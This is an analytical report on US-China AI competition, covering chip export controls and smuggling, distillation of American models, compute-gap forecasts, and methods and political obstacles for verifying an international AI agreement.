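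China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap of about $3 billion is consistent with smuggling, though countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that smuggled chips made up 10% of China's training capacity, with a range of 1% to 40%. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, alleges that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300s, which the export controls forbid.

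### Whether the controls worked

The controls have probably both slowed China's access to computing power and sped up the development of its chip industry. It is hard to tell which effect is larger, because nobody can observe how China would have done without them.

The best evidence of a slowdown comes from Huawei's chips. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading product in 2025 and China's flagship alternative to foreign chips, found logic from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Those supplies are closing, and Huawei has had to build half of this year's output around slower memory.

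The speed at which customers have switched to Huawei is evidence for the opposite effect. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion in 2026, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang put his company's share of the Chinese market at zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Huawei's engineers worked with DeepSeek before the launch of V4 so that the model could run on Ascend chips from the first day. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and the research firm SemiAnalysis expects 100,000 a month in 2028. Beijing had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, but Chinese companies preferred Nvidia until the controls took that choice away.

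So far, the export controls have hurt China more than they have helped it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. They would equal more than three times Huawei's output this year. Someone who cares mainly about the 2030s could still reasonably oppose the controls, because they give Chinese chipmakers demand from captive customers, which a young chip industry needs most.

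The equipment controls also leak. China imported a record $5.7 billion of chip-making equipment from Singapore and $3.4 billion from Malaysia last year, while direct imports from the United States fell to about $2 billion, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. Much of this is older equipment that the rules allow. It can't make the densest chips, but it helps China build the industry around them.

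The controls have had less visible effect on the best Chinese models. Their measured lag behind American models averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025 and did not grow as the rules tightened. A shortage of chips may instead have limited how many customers Chinese companies can serve and how many experiments they can run, and it has given them a reason to copy American models.

### What distillation can and cannot do

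In textbook distillation, a weaker model, the student, sees how likely the stronger one, the teacher, thinks each possible next word is. Training adjusts the student to reduce the difference

$$\sum_y p_T(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_T(y \mid x)}{p_S(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the text so far, $y$ a possible next word, and $p_T$ and $p_S$ the teacher's and student's probabilities. Companies that sell closed access usually return only finished text. A copier then collects the teacher's answers and trains the student to make them more probable, which takes more examples but works.

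Learning from a stronger model's solutions saves a great deal of searching. If a model solves a hard programming task once in 1,000 attempts, it needs 1,000 attempts on average to produce a solution it can learn from. A stronger model that succeeds half the time supplies one after an average of two requests.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Kratsios later accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. DeepSeek has published a response about R1, its January 2025 model, in the peer review of its *Nature* paper that year. It said it had not copied OpenAI's reasoning examples, but that the web pages it trained on contained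 many answers OpenAI's models had written. The Chinese government denies the wider charge.

If each of the 16 million exchanges ran to 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, or 0.16% of the 20 trillion used to train the hypothetical model above. Distillation on this scale can't replace pre-training or the chips it needs, but it could transform post-training, where a few billion well-chosen tokens can change what a model does.

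Test results are weak evidence of whether one developer copied another's model. The Decoder points out that Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks and badly on hacking, and that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. A model trained on Claude's answers would have seen few about advanced hacking, so the pattern is consistent with distillation. It could also arise if the developer had too few chips to train on long tasks, or cared more about coding. GLM-5.2 shows the opposite pattern, with a shorter lag in hacking than overall. The laboratories' account records would be better evidence than any benchmark, but outsiders have not been able to examine them.

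Copying keeps a follower close because the follower can buy a new model's answers as soon as a company releases it. Copying alone cannot put the follower ahead, because the answers contain only what the copied model can already do. The follower's model can go further if its developer keeps only the solutions that pass an automatic check, combines answers from several models, or continues with reinforcement learning afterwards. All of these need computing power, which the follower lacks.

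### Whether the gap will grow

Epoch expects the hardware gap to widen. World sales of AI computing power grow about 2.5-fold a year, so a country has to match that to keep its share, but Huawei will less than double its chip output in 2026. Its chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

How much this would lengthen the models' lag is less obvious. The Institute for Progress estimate that ChinaTalk cites, 13 months for a 16-fold advantage if nobody copied, makes each doubling worth about 3.25 months. If that held at every scale, the lead in months would be

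$$L = 3.25 \log_2 R$$

where $R$ is the ratio of American to Chinese computing power.

| Ratio | Where it comes from | Lead without copying |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Chips sold to each country since 2022 | 9 months |
| 16 | 80,000 Hours | 13 months |
| 25 | Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | 15 months |
| 100 | The same in 2028, if Huawei has only Chinese HBM | 22 months |

The last two ratios exaggerate the American advantage, since they cover a single year's production and one company on each side. Even so, raising the ratio from 16 to 100 adds only nine months to the lag the formula gives. The actual lag is about half of what the formula gives for a 16-fold advantage. If copying continued to halve the lag, a 100-fold advantage would mean about 11 months. Computing power alone seems unlikely to put the United States years ahead this decade.

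AI that speeds up AI research could change this. If both countries doubled their pace when they reached the same level of ability, the lag in months would stay the same while the difference in ability grew. But if American research doubled its pace and Chinese research, with fewer chips to run AI researchers on, sped up by only 50%, the United States would pull ahead each year by another six months of progress at the old pace. The outcome depends on how much extra computing power speeds up research, which nobody has measured well.

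People who expect the gap to close point partly to better algorithms, which let developers do the same work with fewer chips and help everybody once published. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think, an open American model that matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. This efficiency helps a follower catch up with last year's frontier, but it doesn't obviously help the follower more than the leader, who can apply the same methods to a larger stock of chips. It would favour China only if models stopped improving with more computing power, or if Chinese developers made discoveries and kept them secret.

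China could also narrow the gap by improving its own hardware. In *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant gives China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States after 2030, because it might master EUV lithography by then while America runs short of power. Huawei also plans to stack logic dies vertically from 2030, which would pack in more transistors without EUV. In Epoch's optimistic case, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s that year, about a seventh of what Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028. The case for a widening hardware gap is therefore much stronger for the next three years, but after 2030 the outcome depends on machines that China has not yet built.

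The lag of Chinese models on held-out tests over the next two years should show which of these views is right. American developers are now training on far more Blackwell chips than China can match, so if computing power determines the lead, the lag should rise towards a year by the end of 2027. If it stays near six months while the ratio of computing power doubles, copying and better algorithms are compensating for the shortage of chips. A Chinese model that solved tasks no released American model can solve would point to better algorithms, because its developer could not have copied that ability. If AI is speeding up American research, the gap in test scores should widen even if the lag in months does not.

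### Where use matters more than the best score

Chinese companies have got round part of their chip shortage by publishing their models' weights, so they don't have to serve every user themselves. Foreign customers run the models on hardware they own or rent, most of it American, so Chinese models can spread without Chinese chips. The November rule limits what Chinese companies can rent in Malaysia, but it doesn't stop a Malaysian company from downloading Qwen.

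A study by MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese developers' models made up 17% of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than the American share. Downloads are a crude measure of use, because one company may download a model hundreds of times while another serves millions of people from a single copy. But they indicate which models programmers build on, and a program built around one model tends to keep using that model's successors.

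Wide use could eventually help Chinese chips as well. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have begun to run popular models and to train new ones, and suggests that the world's AI developers could come to centre on China. Chinese laboratories still prefer Western chips for training, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Each popular model that Huawei's engineers adapt exposes faults they can fix, much as American laboratories helped Nvidia find faults in its products. But Huawei can't yet fill its orders in China, so it can hardly exploit these improvements abroad.

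Having the highest-scoring model matters little for routine work such as summarizing records. Small models that run on a phone or in a car also have an obvious market in connected devices, an industry that China dominates. If much of the world comes to rely on Chinese models, their safeguards will affect far more people than those of a frontier model that few can afford.

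## How compliance with an agreement could be checked

The chips behind the American lead are the part of AI that outsiders can count most easily. A company can copy a model or an algorithm without leaving a trace, but a large training run needs a building full of chips and as much electricity as a small city. Under most plans for verifying an AI agreement, inspectors would therefore start with the chips and work out what their owners are doing with them. How much the inspectors need to learn depends on the rule they are checking.

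### What each kind of rule requires

If the two countries agreed that companies must test whether frontier models could help someone make biological weapons before releasing them, an inspector would have to confirm that the test was fair, that the company released the model it tested, and that it isn't also running an untested model. With a ceiling on training compute, the inspector needs to know less about each model, because the limit applies only to the amount of computation, but must account for every large group of chips in the country. A ban on a particular use, like the one in the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, is harder to check than either, because an army can use the same model to summarize supply reports and to choose targets.

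*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford report, rated several kinds of agreement by whether governments could already verify them and whether they could after five years of serious effort. The report deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will be able to spread training across many small sites with little loss.

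| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025 | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks, or sharing chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate some risk of misuse | The same |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

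The row on data centres covers both testing rules and compute ceilings. Compliance is hardest to check for weapons, because they move around and armies keep secret how the weapons work.

Governments can also choose a rule to suit the checks they have. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws warnings for AI from the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963. Washington wanted each side to allow seven on-site inspections a year, Moscow offered two or three, and they never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes. A ceiling on very large training runs would be somewhat like the ban they signed, because the sites are visible from space. A rule on what a company teaches a model would be more like a ban on underground tests,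 because it would be harder to check from a distance.

### The questions an inspector has to answer

An inspector needs to know whether a country's declared sites are doing what it claims, whether it has sites it hasn't declared, and what happens to a model after training. Baker, Kulp and colleagues concentrate on the first two questions in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 interviews with experts. They point out that a government that intends to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught, so a scheme is only as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 99% of false reports from declared sites but only 20% of hidden sites, a government could cheat at a hidden site with a 20% chance of being caught.

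A worked example shows what a hidden site would involve. Take a training run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations on chips that each deliver $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, about what an H100 manages in practice. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run needs

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 7.8 \times 10^{6}} \approx 160{,}000 \text{ chips}$$

The chips draw about 225 megawatts in total, at 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling and the rest of the server. Together they have about twice the computing power of Huawei's site at Horinger, the largest that Epoch AI has found in China.

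Suppose a country hides a tenth as many chips at a secret site. Those 16,000 chips would draw about 22 megawatts and need 900 days for the same run. By then, a rival would probably have better models. A ceiling can therefore be useful even if inspectors miss some chips, as long as they keep any hidden stock small enough that cheating takes years.

The methods for doing this differ in what they show and what they give away.

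| Method | What it can show | What the inspector learns | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns which chips | Each owner's stock | Partial, mostly through export controls |
| Satellite and power data | Where the large sites are | Location and rough size | In use |
| On-site inspection | Whether the declared chips are present and intact | Layout and equipment | Ready, but no AI agreement provides for it |
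| Devices on chips or network links | What the chips have been doing | Ideally only whether they kept the rule | Small pilots |
| Re-running logged training | Whether the log is true | Ideally only pass or fail | Small pilots |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything that staff know | Possibly trade secrets | Ready in principle |

### Counting the chips

A chip register would list every advanced AI chip and its owner. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a version in which monitors count chips as they leave the factory and record each one's serial number. Whoever holds the chips during cutting, packaging and shipping is responsible for any that go missing. Once the chips reach a data centre, the owner's name goes into a shared directory. Owners then report resales and breakages, and inspectors check a random sample of entries.

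This is feasible because so few companies can make the parts. TSMC and ASML are bottlenecks, and three companies make almost all the high-bandwidth memory. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think that tracking new chips would work today, and that in the worst case governments could stop production at any factory they couldn't monitor. Their argument is strongest for chips made outside China. Huawei's chips for this year have more than five times the computing power in the worked example, and most of them come from Chinese factories, so the register would need monitors there too.

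Existing chips are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming the owner, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would remain unaccounted for after a thorough search. Epoch estimates that the smuggled chips in China at the end of 2025 were equivalent to 660,000 H100s, enough for four runs of the size above. Beijing would have to declare chips that Washington had forbidden it to own, and Washington would presumably have to promise not to punish anyone for them.

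The United States has already built part of a register for its own purposes. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), data centres abroad that serve companies in China have had to identify their end users since November, but a requirement to track the chips is still a Senate proposal. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends treating such controls as a trial for later agreements, because a method that can find a diverted chip in Malaysia could also confirm that a declared chip is in Shanghai.

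### Looking from outside

Satellites can detect large data centres by the equipment that cools the chips inside. A 10-megawatt data centre, enough for about 10,000 H100s, usually has a row of large cooling towers that would look odd on any other building its size. One computer program that looks for such features found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Smaller sites use much the same cooling equipment as hospitals and hotels.

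Electricity records can help confirm a suspicion that a site houses AI chips, because the chips draw nearly constant power day and night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too, and the inspector needs the power company's help. Satellite monitoring is the least objectionable method because it requires nobody's permission and reveals little beyond a site's location and size. However, it can't show whether a site is training a model, running a finished one or computing a weather forecast.

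The hidden site in the example draws 22 megawatts, comfortably above the 10-megawatt level at which satellites work well, but it might still go undetected. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study of sites whose owners were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government could deliberately hide between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range that includes the 16,000 chips in the example. They add that intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites than researchers using public sources can.

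### Inspecting a sample

Inspectors would visit the sites a country declares. In Shavit's plan, the inspector picks serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. The inspector confirms that each chip is present, reads its record of recent work, and looks for signs of tampering. A company that doesn't want foreigners in its building could send the servers to a neutral site, after removing any storage that holds secrets. If the company refuses altogether, the inspector can treat the refusal as a sign of guilt, as a financial auditor would. American inspectors checked randomly chosen Russian missiles in a similar way under the START treaties.

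The number of checks depends on how much of the stock took part in the violation. If a fraction $f$ of the chips carries evidence of it, the number of random inspections that will find at least one of them with probability $p$ is

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-f)}$$

The 160,000 chips in the example are 0.8% of a world stock of 20 million, so about 370 inspections would find at least one of them with 95% probability. A smaller run uses fewer chips, so it is harder to catch. Shavit estimates that catching a run of $10^{25}$ operations anywhere in the world, within 30 days of its end and with 90% probability, would take 232,000 inspections a year. The estimate assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear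 material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as possible now, but says it takes a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes video tours in which a distant auditor tells the person holding the camera where to go, and rates them as relatively well established and relatively invasive. The most demanding kind of audit, which even its proponents don't think is feasible yet, would combine surprise visits, monitoring designed to catch active deception, and the destruction of sample chips to see what is inside.

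### Recording what the chips do

Inspectors can confirm that every declared chip is in its place and still not know what the chips have been computing. To find out, they need a record kept by the chips or by a device attached to them.

In Shavit's design, each chip stops for a moment at random times, perhaps once every ten days, and copies the part of the model in its memory. It then computes a hash of the copy, a short string that would be different if even one number in the copy changed. Nobody can work back from the hash to the model. The company keeps the copy and the inspector gets only the hash, but if the inspector later asks for the copy, the company can't substitute another one. Shavit concedes that some chips would have to be exempt, because companies also use them for work such as climate modelling and there is no simple way to tell the difference.

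Some leading chips already have a feature, called confidential computing, that could support this sort of record. The chip keeps its data encrypted and signs a statement of which program it ran. Cloud companies offer the feature to customers who don't trust them with their data. For governments to rely on it, China would have to trust Nvidia's chips and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. That is difficult because, according to Harack and colleagues, nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. They also expect that chips with new monitoring features would take several years to make up much of the world's stock.

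Devices outside the chip avoid some of this. A network tap copies the data passing between chips, and a power meter indicates how heavily the chips are being used. Such devices can use older, simpler components that both countries know how to make and inspect, and a company could fit them to chips it already owns. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and install them with as little as several months of focused work, though they say much is unknown about the cost and difficulty at scale. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording only what enters and leaves a whole cluster through its link to the outside world. That leaves far fewer places to guard, but somebody else must interpret the raw evidence.

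Engineers have begun to build such equipment. The hardware firm Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, says it is building a pilot system with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s. A start-up called Lucid Computing has fitted equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team attacks it and publishes the results, including the failures. This is the builders' own account, and a rack holds a few dozen chips at most, thousands of times fewer than are used in the example run. More than 100 researchers and engineers compared such methods at a meeting in May, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), but Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, still describes the engineers working on this as a small group.

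### Running part of the training again

A hash proves that a company hasn't changed its training records since the hash was made, but not that the records were accurate to begin with. An inspector can test their accuracy by repeating some of the training and comparing the results with the records.

The company keeps a log of the whole training run, including its settings, the training data in order, and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. The inspector picks one interval at random, takes the copy saved at its start, and trains it on the logged data. The result should closely match the copy saved at the end of that interval. The inspector has to allow some margin because tiny differences in how chips round numbers add up. The log must also agree with the hashes that the chips recorded during the run.

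The formula for inspections applies here too. If 1% of the intervals in a log are false, 300 random checks find at least one with

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

probability. The number of checks doesn't depend on the length of the log, so checking a very large run costs relatively little. If the company divides its $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations into 100,000 intervals, 300 of them take 0.3% of the original computing, which 1,000 chips could do in about six weeks. But a violation that takes up very little of the run would probably escape. If only one interval in 10,000 is false, 300 checks find it 3% of the time.

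No developer would hand its model and data to a foreign inspector. Both Shavit and Harack et al. instead propose a neutral data centre that the two sides would build and guard together and keep disconnected from outside networks. The company would load its log, the inspector would load the tests, and only the results would leave. The inspector could keep the tests secret, which matters for a rule on testing before release, because a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass. The same data centre could therefore be used to check compliance with both a testing rule and a compute ceiling.

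In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened, without revealing a model's weights or data.

Amodo's rack is a small pilot of this kind of re-running. A neutral data centre that both governments trust is still only a proposal. The mathematics also needs work. Researchers have fooled early versions of the method with false logs, and Shavit leaves a secure version as an open problem. He notes that inspectors have one advantage, because the company must commit to a log before it knows how they will check it.

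### Asking the people who work there

A large training run involves many people, and any of them might disclose what they know. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes the simplest methods to set up, because they need no new technology and have precedents in other fields. They can also reveal things that no device would record, such as an instruction to keep a model off the list for testing.

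How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If 100 people know and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is 87%. With 10 people, it is 18%. These figures assume that each person decides independently, which is doubtful in a country where the state can threaten everyone at once. Baker and colleagues outline ways to protect whistleblowers from suppression by their own state.

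The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes whistleblower protection alongside software and hardware methods, and says that companies' own reports can't replace outside checks. Baker and colleagues hope to combine six layers of evidence: features on the chips, network taps, other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and the work of intelligence agencies. Three independent methods that each have an even chance of catching a violation would together have a seven-in-eight chance of catching it. The real chance may be lower, because a government that can deceive one method may find it easier to deceive the next.

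### After the training ends

Checking compliance gets harder once a model exists, because its weights are a file that a company or a thief can copy without anyone noticing. Shavit says that his system can't deal with copies, and that policing them would mean watching what people do on their own computers, which he rejects. For open-weight models, which include most of China's best, an inspector would have to finish checking before the developer publishes the weights.

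More can be checked if the weights stay on the company's machines. Amodo says it could be possible to check, for example, that a group of chips is only running models and not training them, or that the model on those chips has passed certain tests. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips might keep a model encrypted so that only other monitored chips could read it. Dong wants tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Such records could have shown within hours where the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from, and tracing attacks that quickly would also make an incident channel more useful.

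Developers can also change a finished model with further training, which may take little computing power. A draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, therefore sets a separate limit of $10^{23}$ operations for such training. At the speeds in the example, 32 chips would reach that limit in 90 days. Just holding one copy of Kimi K3 in memory takes slightly more than 32 chips.

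### MIRI's treaty and the problem of the ceiling

The treaty proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) is the strictest of the main proposals. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop the development of more dangerous AI while leaving people free to use today's safe applications. The treaty would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, less than half of what Google used for its PaLM model in 2022, and monitor those above $10^{22}$. Owners would have to move their chips into monitored buildings. Monitoring would begin at the equivalent of 16 H100s, which fit into two ordinary servers. If inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and a chip factory that nobody could track would have to stop production. The treaty would also restrict dangerous research.

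Other proposals set the ceiling much higher. Koopmanschap and Barten, who compare eight of them, report a limit of $10^{25}$ operations from Al Ramiah and colleagues, and $10^{27}$ from both Aguirre and Miotti and colleagues. The choice largely decides which checks will work. On the chips from the worked example:

| Ceiling, in operations | Chips for a 90-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{27}$ | 320,000 | 450 MW |
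| $5 \times 10^{26}$ | 160,000 | 225 MW |
| $10^{25}$ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| $10^{24}$ | 320 | 0.45 MW |

Satellites would help check compliance with the two higher ceilings. Under the two lower ones, a prohibited training run could fit in an ordinary-looking building, so a treaty would depend on the chip register and on insiders who report violations. MIRI insists on gathering the chips together because its proposed ceiling is low.

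A high ceiling doesn't stay useful for long, however, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a given ability requires. If the requirement falls to a third of its previous level each year, after two years it is a ninth of what it was, and the $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations of the example become about $5.6 \times 10^{25}$. The hidden site with 16,000 chips would then need 100 days instead of 900. Governments could lower the ceiling to keep up, but in less than three years a 90-day run at the ceiling would draw under 10 megawatts. Faster chips would make this happen sooner.

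Baker and colleagues would apply the rules to anyone who uses thousands of the leading chips of the day for several months, rather than set a fixed compute threshold. Shavit likewise expects the most worrying training runs to be those near the frontier, which will stay large. This approach works well if the aim is to give society time to adapt to each new generation of models. It doesn't help with a specific danger such as a model that can design a pathogen, which stays just as dangerous when it takes less compute to train. A compute ceiling can only delay that danger, perhaps by a few years. MIRI would restrict research to slow improvements in algorithms, but research is much harder to monitor than chip use.

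### Other limits, and how long the work would take

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as ceilings fall. Two of the eight proposals they compare contain no method for this search. They also point out that a working chip register would make it easier, because if the register records every new chip, inspectors need to find only the chips that a country hid when the agreement began.

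If developers can train a model across many small sites, inspectors gain little from watching only the large ones, so they would have to monitor individual chips wherever they are. Such monitoring would cost more as the number of owners grows, and it would leave out gaming chips, the best of which are nearly as powerful as those made for AI.

None of these methods deals with stolen weights, although encryption on the chip might make theft harder. Military sites are the most difficult gap. A government could move its largest cluster onto a base if the agreement exempted military sites, but including them would require an army to admit its rival's inspectors. Harack and colleagues advise governments to build AI data centres away from secret equipment from the start. They also want researchers to explore data centres in containers that inspectors could check and seal before the army moves them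 to an undisclosed location. Nobody has shown that this would satisfy both sides.

Estimates of how long it would take to set up checks vary with the method. Interviews and visits could start almost at once. Harack and colleagues estimate that the first devices outside the chip would take months, and that reliable checks on what data centres compute would take a few years of intense work. Baker and colleagues give no date, and warn that a determined government could probably get round the technical methods until researchers solve a long list of problems. Their paper had not been peer reviewed, but progress since then gives little reason to think they were too pessimistic. More than a year later, the pilots cover racks rather than whole data centres. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, still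 says that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

Governments could still pause training before the verification tools are ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, says that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Confirming that a building has no power is much easier than finding out what its chips are calculating. But the same chips also run the models that companies and hospitals already use, so the main benefit of better tools would be to let governments stop training without stopping that use. Harack and colleagues' estimate of a few years starts when governments begin a serious effort, and neither the September texts nor the accounts of the Shenzhen summit mention such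 an effort.

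## Distrust, secrecy and domestic politics as obstacles

Even with working tools for checking an AI agreement, each government would still have to let its rival use them, and governments have usually refused such checks on their weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that they refuse because inspectors who can confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons also learn how to attack the base. This would explain why arms control agreements are rare even though arms races are expensive and two rivals should both prefer to preserve the balance between them at lower cost. The usual explanation is that each side fears secret cheating, but a government could remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors look anywhere.

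### Two conditions on transparency

Let $t$ be the chance that inspectors catch a breach in time to respond. It must be high enough that the inspected country expects to lose by cheating. It must also be low enough that the other country doesn't learn so much that it would rather break the agreement and use the information. An agreement is possible only if some level of transparency meets both conditions:

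$$t_{\min} \le t \le t_{\max}$$

A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how this can fail. Suppose that cheating gains the inspected country 6 points if it succeeds and costs it 4 if inspectors catch it. Cheating stops paying when

$$6(1-t) \le 4t$$

which means that $t$ must be at least 0.6. The inspecting country gains 3 points by keeping the agreement. If it breaks the agreement, it can exploit what its inspectors learned, which is worth $vt$ points. Here $v$ is the value of everything that full transparency would reveal. The inspecting country keeps its word as long as $vt$ is no more than 3. In the mild case $v$ is 4, and in the severe case it is 6.

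| Chance of catching a breach | Expected gain from cheating | Value of what inspectors learn, mild case | The same, severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.7 | −1.0 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 0.8 | −2.0 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

In the mild case, any level of transparency between 0.6 and 0.75 satisfies both countries. In the severe case no level does, because the inspected country would cheat below 0.6 and the inspecting country would break the agreement above 0.5.

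If inspections revealed nothing of military use, the two countries could always agree, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could inspect more. Satellites and spies also help, and they need no permission, so a country that can reach 0.6 with them alone doesn't have to ask for inspectors.

### Which case AI resembles

AI looks like a hard case for arms control. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) sorted 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely armies and the civilian economy use them. Inspectors have to search harder when the two uses look alike, and each search exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widespread. Five technologies, including cyber weapons, drones and satellites, had both problems. Only one of the five, modern biotechnology, produced an arms control agreement,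 and that agreement had serious flaws. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join this group, because what makes a system military is hidden in its code, which governments won't want to show.

This forecast applies much better to a ban on autonomous military action than to a ceiling on training computation. A ceiling would cover both armies and companies, so inspectors would need to know how much computation went into a model but not what the model was for. They would still have to enter buildings that serve both military and commercial customers. The Pentagon, for example, buys cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

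Both conditions are harder to meet because weights are easy to copy. A country can break a rule about models by moving a file, so inspectors have to watch more closely. They may also take away more than a weapons inspector could, since the weights of a model as large as Kimi K3 fit on one large hard drive.

American companies have more to lose from inspections than Chinese ones, which already publish the weights of most of their best models. American developers also keep their training methods secret, and Chinese inspectors who learned those methods could shorten the American lead without anyone breaking the agreement.

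A limit on the largest training runs at civilian sites is probably close to the mild case, provided inspectors never handle model weights or code. Rules on military use are much closer to the severe case.

### What earlier arms talks suggest

The two conditions explain a good deal of the record. The table combines cases from both studies.

| Subject of the talks | Could spies or satellites catch a breach? | What inspections threatened to reveal | Result |
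|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1922 and 1930 | Yes, because ships took years to build in the open | Nothing, since none were needed | Treaties without inspections |
| Air and land forces between the world wars | No | How weak Britain's forces were | No agreement |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | No | Military and commercial secrets | Treaty without inspections |
| Anti-satellite weapons, 1978 to 1989 | No | What other satellites could do | No agreement |
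| Medium-range missiles, 1987 | No, because the launchers moved | Other missiles, until negotiators narrowed the checks | Treaty with inspections |

The Biological Weapons Convention fails the first condition. It bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992. Governments later spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly to protect the secrets of its drug companies and its defences against biological attack.

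*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that military AI would be even harder to verify than biological weapons, since software is intangible and changes quickly. That seems right for fine-tuning a model or putting it into a weapon, which need little equipment. It is less apt for a large training run, which can need 225 megawatts of power, far more than a biological laboratory uses.

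The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is more encouraging. In the first round of talks, the United States asked for inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen American stealth technology and radar. In the second round, the two sides agreed on much narrower checks. Inspectors at the gate of a missile factory used a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of a banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The Soviet leadership had also concluded that its generals were mostly protecting themselves from embarrassment. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

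In the example's terms, the negotiators had reduced $v$. They accepted that the Soviet Union could hide some violations, because the checks only had to catch enough of them to make cheating not worth the risk. Engineers are trying to do the same for AI by designing devices that report only whether a data centre kept the rule.

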